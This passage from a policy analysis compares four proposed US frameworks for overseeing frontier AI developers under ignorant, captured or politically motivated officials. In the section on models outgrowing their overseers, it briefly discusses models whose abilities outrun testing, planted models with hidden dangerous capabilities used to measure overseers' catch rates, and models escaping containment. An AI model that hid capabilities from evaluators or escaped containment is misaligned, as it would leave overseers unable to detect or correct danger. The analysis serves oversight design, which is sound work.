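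F₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, x is the share of decisions that go through the system, and s is how standardised the procedure is. The term μ₀ covers weaknesses that exist without the system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. Standardising the procedure lowers F₀ by making open lawbreaking easier to catch, but it also makes the procedure easier to learn. The table uses invented figures, with x at 1 and μ₀ at 0.05.

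| Standardisation (s) | Open lawbreaking succeeds (F₀) | Any abuse succeeds, η = 0.6 | Any abuse succeeds, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 53% | 37% |

With η at 0.6, some standardisation helps, but full standardisation leaves the public slightly worse off than none. Peterson proposes three ways to make the system harder to exploit: limit how many drafts an official can submit, separate the people who run the check from those who act on it, and reverse bad decisions quickly. Waiting to add these safeguards is risky because a temporary push for efficiency can leave behind a system that later governments, even well-meaning ones, find too expensive to rebuild fully.

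The paper has no field data and is not about regulating AI developers, but it is relevant because some AI overseers will probably use AI to check their own draft orders. The model also complicates the case for fixed licensing criteria, because a hostile successor can learn from a published list of hazards which reasons will pass. The list is still worth having, since almost any reason would pass without one. The agency should keep every draft, and a court should examine the evidence behind the agency's reason as well as its wording.

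### Models that outgrow their overseers

Oversight can also weaken when the government stays the same and the models improve. Models may gain abilities faster than anyone can test them, so each evaluation covers a smaller share of what a model can do. Lawsuits become harder to win when many AI agents from different companies contribute to a harm and nobody can tell which one caused it. Chip controls should stay effective longer because chips are physical, though efficiency gains weaken these controls too. Companies' self-restraint is least reliable when competition is most intense, which may be when the models are most dangerous.

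This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and it leaves out how better AI helps overseers, for instance in searching developers' records. The mock reviews suggested earlier, in which a team plants models with hidden dangerous abilities, would show whether overseers are catching fewer of these models over time.

The number of planted models has to be large enough to distinguish poor performance from bad luck. An overseer that normally catches 70 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of catching half or fewer of ten planted models, but less than a 1 per cent chance of catching half or fewer of 40. The statute could automatically require a second evaluator whenever the catch rate fell below a set level, so that no official had to admit failure first. The tests would need steady funding. Mengesha warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that monitoring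 without continuous investment decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

### Independence on paper

A legal guarantee of independence may not protect a regulator from the political system around it. A Narrow Path, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligent AI for 20 years, relies on national regulators that are insulated from politics. They could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

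China would probably struggle to supply independent AI regulators. Its agencies work within a system led by the Communist Party, which also wants a strong AI industry, and local officials benefit from the growth and prestige that a successful AI lab brings. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors. Even if it remained formally independent, an AI regulator under similar pressure might overlook one under-reported training run, then accept a weak test, and eventually let a lab build what the treaty forbids.

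China's civil nuclear industry suggests that technical competence and outside inspection are a more realistic aim than independence from the Communist Party. Its regulators are not independent of the Party either, but they are technically competent and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI is harder to verify, because a training run leaves less physical evidence than nuclear material does. Still, outside inspectors can find failures that a regulator could hide behind a promise of independence.

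After *Trump v. Slaughter*, American drafters face a milder version of the same problem. A clause calling an AI agency independent would mean little if the president could fire its head at will. Drafters should assume that the president can, and give people outside the president's control enough information to notice what happens after a firing.

### Signs that an overseer is failing

Unexplained reversals are the easiest warning sign to see. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found, identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. The next day, it formally designated the company a supply chain risk. New evidence can justify a sudden change, but the agency should be able to say what that evidence was. Mengesha proposes a registry in which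 companies and government agencies record in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. An agency that departed from its own plan would have to explain why.

**Unequal treatment of rivals** shows up in waiting times, requests for more tests and the conditions attached to approvals. Even a few cases can be informative. If two similar developers each submit four comparable applications, the chance that the four longest waits all fall to one particular developer by luck is 1 in 70. Differences between the models may explain the gap, so such a pattern is a reason to ask for the files, not proof of a grudge.

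**Unread reports** are harder to detect, because an agency can acknowledge a report without opening it. The agency should publish how many reports it received, how many led it to ask a question and how long it took to ask. An inspector could also have a developer put a deliberate contradiction in a report, see whether the agency asks about it, and have the developer correct it afterward.

**Staff leaving for the companies they oversee** is weak evidence of favoritism by itself, since good testers are in demand everywhere. Outsiders should look at who left and what they decided in their last year. If a senior official approved a developer's models unusually quickly, overruled the testers and then joined that developer, someone should reopen those approvals.

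## Four US proposals put through the test

As of 5 December 2026, four detailed proposals for federal oversight of frontier developers are in circulation, three from members of Congress and one from Anthropic. None is law. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

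- **The FRONTIER Act** has two versions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in the House on 23 July, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan revised it in November. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.
- **The MONITOR Act** is a Senate bill. Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.
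- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and the draft about two weeks later, but have not introduced a bill.
- **Anthropic's draft** became public on 16 October, when Politico published a copy that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. It is not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

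All four proposals would give the Commerce Department the main federal powers. The test is how each would work if the officials there were honest but ignorant, captured by the industry, or pursuing political ends. The proposals should be compared with current law, which already provides some oversight. California, New York and Illinois require reports of serious incidents, people can sue over harm, and federal officials who want to stop a model use powers meant for export control and procurement.

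### FRONTIER's private evaluators

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, reserves its strictest duties for "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must choose and hire a private evaluator licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The evaluator judges whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. It reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. No model needs approval before release, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

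An ignorant under secretary would struggle to tell a rigorous evaluator from a lax one. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition among evaluators to help, because no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent. But an evaluator may be slow because it is thorough, and developers would have the same reason to avoid it that Gujarat's factories had to avoid honest auditors.

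King also expects evaluators to fear losing their licences. They have some reason to, because the under secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. But revocation depends on someone noticing the failure. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, called for private verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill makes evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

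The standard they apply is also unusually hard to check. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hayek's objection applies most strongly to this kind of judgment. A lax evaluator could approve almost anything by predicting large benefits, and an ignorant official would struggle to prove the prediction wrong.

A captured under secretary could do a great deal of damage by never licensing an evaluator, because the duty to hire one begins only a year after the government first licenses an evaluator that has room for a client. Incident reports and audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans have separate start dates, so some oversight would remain. The under secretary can also raise the compute threshold that defines a frontier model, now 10²⁶ operations, but cannot lower it. King thinks officials should be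 able to move it in either direction. He also points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the strictest tier if it had little revenue.

State attorneys general can request the reports and sue developers for violations, which gives the public a second set of enforcers. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must stop while the federal case continues. A federal official friendly to the developer could therefore file a weak case, which would halt the state's, and then settle.

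These weaknesses matter more because the July bill also overrides state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), defends a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But if the under secretary were captured, Illinois could lose its mandatory audits before any federal evaluator had started work. The November revision removes the worst outcome by leaving stronger state laws in place, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

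### FRONTIER's emergency orders

The emergency order is the power most useful to a political official. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding against a model, but can ignore the advice. The under secretary is also in a weak position to resist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary appoints this official without the Senate confirmation that every other under secretary in the department needs.

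A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and during that time no court can review it except on constitutional grounds. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses conducts it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. A federal court can overturn a final order, but only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a deferential standard.

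In the worked example, a three-month delay causes a loss of 4. At that rate, a vindictive provisional order against a safe model would cause a loss of about 2, compared with 0.6 under the 14-day limit suggested earlier. A final order could bring the total to nearly 6 before the first renewal. Several provisions limit the abuse. The Secretary must state what would end the order, tell Congress within three days, and have materially different facts before issuing a second provisional order over the same conduct.

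The bill's most original protection makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypasses it is unenforceable. But officials could avoid the procedure by giving another reason for the restriction. The June order against Anthropic's models cited their possible use by foreign military intelligence, and the Pentagon's designation cited fear that Anthropic might alter Claude. The protection might not cover either reason.

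The best single amendment to FRONTIER would be to assign evaluators by public lottery, starting on a fixed date, so that neither a developer nor a political official could pick a friendly one. The draw should include the federal testing centre until there are enough licensed evaluators. Otherwise, an under secretary could block assessments by refusing to license anyone.

### MONITOR's approval before release

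MONITOR would require a licence for advanced models and, like FRONTIER, use private verification organisations for testing. It would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues do not report who would choose the evaluator, how long officials could take to decide, or how a court would review a refusal. Unless the bill sets its own rules, the general law on federal agencies would let a court overturn an arbitrary refusal and order a decision if the agency had delayed unreasonably.

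The worked example's licensing figures apply most directly to this bill. At the original stakes, licensing under an ignorant official was slightly better than no regime. MONITOR's outside evaluations might improve that result, because an official who cannot run tests could still read a clear warning. The evaluations would help less if developers chose the evaluators.

A captured official would approve nearly everything. The public might then trust an approval that meant little, and developers would cite it when someone sued them. The surviving state laws would limit the damage, because states could still investigate incidents involving federally approved models. The result would probably be close to current law.

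A political official could do much more harm, most easily by leaving an application undecided. If the self-serving official's delays in the worked example lasted a year instead of three months, the average harm from them would rise from 1.9 to 7.6 per model. A developer could sue to force a decision, but the case might take longer than the review should have.

This is still a close judgment, because the administration already controls some releases without a licensing law. A published statute would at least give companies something to enforce, but it would protect them less if officials could use other laws against a model they had just approved, as they reportedly did with Fable 5 in June.

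MONITOR needs a 60-day deadline and a default for each type of model. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release a model it was able to switch off later, but an open-weight model would stay blocked unless a court intervened. In the earlier calculation, an ignorant review justified a delay of slightly less than 60 days, and a competent review justified a much longer one. The deadline would cut the loss from delaying half of all safe models to about 1.3.

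### SAFE's evaluators inside the companies

Schiff had earlier called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that idea than MONITOR does, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

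The arrangement addresses the knowledge problem better than the other proposals because evaluators who work alongside engineers can learn things that never reach a formal report. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a different framework, notes that with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry.

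The evaluators would still need funding. Eight at each of five developers, at a hypothetical full cost of $250,000 per evaluator, would use up the US testing centre's $10 million budget. Without more money from Congress, they would have to rely on the companies' own tests, and the government would again see only what developers chose to show it.

Evaluators who spend every day at one company may also come to share its assumptions. Moving them between companies would reduce that risk, though they would have to learn a new company's systems after each move. A captured Commerce Secretary might ignore even a good evaluator's warning.

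SAFE's best protection against ignorance and capture is its liability rule, which makes developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim can sue without waiting for a federal official to notice the danger. The threat of lawsuits could also make companies hold back some dangerous models even if every overseer did nothing. Liability is weaker against the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay more than it has, and some victims may not be able to prove which model harmed them.

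State law would also remain in force. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". A state could therefore act when a captured federal official would not.

These protections do less to restrain a political official, who would have more powers than under any of the other proposals. Evaluators inside a company would see unreleased models and trade secrets. The US testing centre could also make developers specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such limits might prevent a dangerous acceleration in automated AI research, but officials could use them to hold back one company while its rival caught up. A published limit that applied to every developer would be much harder to abuse. The sponsors promise due process and call the emergency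 power targeted, but they do not explain in their announcement what a judge could do about a bad order.

The timing makes this worse because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could stop a model without much of the evidence that the new evaluators are supposed to provide. If the president signed the law in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, as a new presidential term began, so legislators would have to vote on the bill without knowing who would run it.

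The delay would be risky under good officials too. At 18 new frontier models a year, 27 would appear before most of the rules took effect. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 75 per cent. State laws and emergency orders might catch some of the dangerous ones.

Congress should amend SAFE so that liability begins on the day the president signs the law. Liability can start then because courts already exist, while evaluators still have to be hired and safety standards written. Developers would have a reason to be careful throughout the 18 months, even if Commerce were late or the next administration had no interest in the law.

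### Anthropic's draft and the judge

Anthropic's draft gives officials the least power of the four. Outside evaluators, who could certify themselves, would assess developers' models and safety practices. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what makes a model safe. To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

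The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects critics' objections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft would have the judge weigh the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

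Calvin fairly criticizes the drafting of the judge's instructions, but the flaw may have limited effect. The department would have to prove that the model was dangerous, so a judge would hear about the harm from leaving it available. The complaint about auditors is stronger, given what happened when car owners and bond issuers could choose who judged them.

The case for the draft is that Anthropic has seen what officials can do without a judge's permission, in the June export order and in its dispute with the Pentagon. Hashim thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety, but accepts that the company has been targeted by "a capricious executive branch". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

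The worked example gives the court requirement some support. Suppose the judge refuses 80 per cent of petitions against safe models and 20 per cent of petitions against dangerous ones, the rates used earlier for a court that decides afresh. Suppose also that the court prevents 80 per cent of the other abuse. If officials make the same mistakes as in the licensing example, the average loss is 1.44 under a competent official and 5.38 under a self-serving one. Without the court, licensing produces average losses of 0.69 and 8.4 respectively. Requiring a petition is better once the chance of a self-serving official exceeds about a fifth. If the loss from a dangerous release is 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold rises to about four-fifths.

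The calculation assumes that officials have the same evidence under both designs. Anthropic's draft would probably leave them with less, because a lax evaluator would have told them the model was fine. An ignorant official might see no reason to go to court, or might lose a good case by arguing it badly.

Under a captured official, nobody in the federal government would file a petition, and the draft would stop states from acting instead. Developers would then face weaker oversight than they do today. The draft has useful provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research, but a captured department would have little reason to enforce them.

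After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

The most helpful amendment would remove the override of state law altogether. Federal officials would still have to convince a judge, which protects developers from a vindictive administration, but a captured department could no longer stop everyone else from acting.

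### The results compared

The table compares each proposal, before the suggested amendments, with current law.

| Proposal | Ignorant overseer | Overseer captured by industry | Overseer with political ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July bill | Slightly better: regular outside reports, but developers choose the evaluator | Worse: evaluations may never start, and state rules disappear | About the same: orders expire, but no ordinary court review for up to 45 days |
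| FRONTIER, November revision | Slightly better, for the same reason | Slightly better: stronger state laws survive | About the same, if the July limits on emergency orders remain |
| MONITOR | Slightly better: outside tests inform approvals | About the same: easy approvals, but states can act | Worse: officials can stall an application |
| SAFE | Better: evaluators inside companies, plus liability | Better: victims and states can still sue | Slightly worse: broad powers, with emergency orders available first |
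| Anthropic's draft | Slightly worse: unreliable audits replace state rules | Worse: nobody petitions, and states cannot step in | Better: officials must convince a judge |

Several of these judgments are close. MONITOR's result under a political official could improve to "about the same" if the bill required prompt written decisions and stopped officials from using other laws to block a licensed model. SAFE's might also improve if judges could quickly review its emergency orders. Anthropic's draft might do slightly better than current law under an ignorant official if evaluators proved more careful than Bullock expects.

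FRONTIER's emergency power is the hardest to judge. A company that receives an improvised order today can go to court immediately, while under the July bill it might have to wait 45 days. In return, it would get a written explanation, an expiry date and some protection against orders issued under other laws. The value of that protection depends on whether judges would let officials avoid it by calling the same danger something else.

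The judgments about capture are firmer where a proposal overrides state law, because a federal official can then do damage just by leaving a new power unused, and there is no need to guess how the official would use it.
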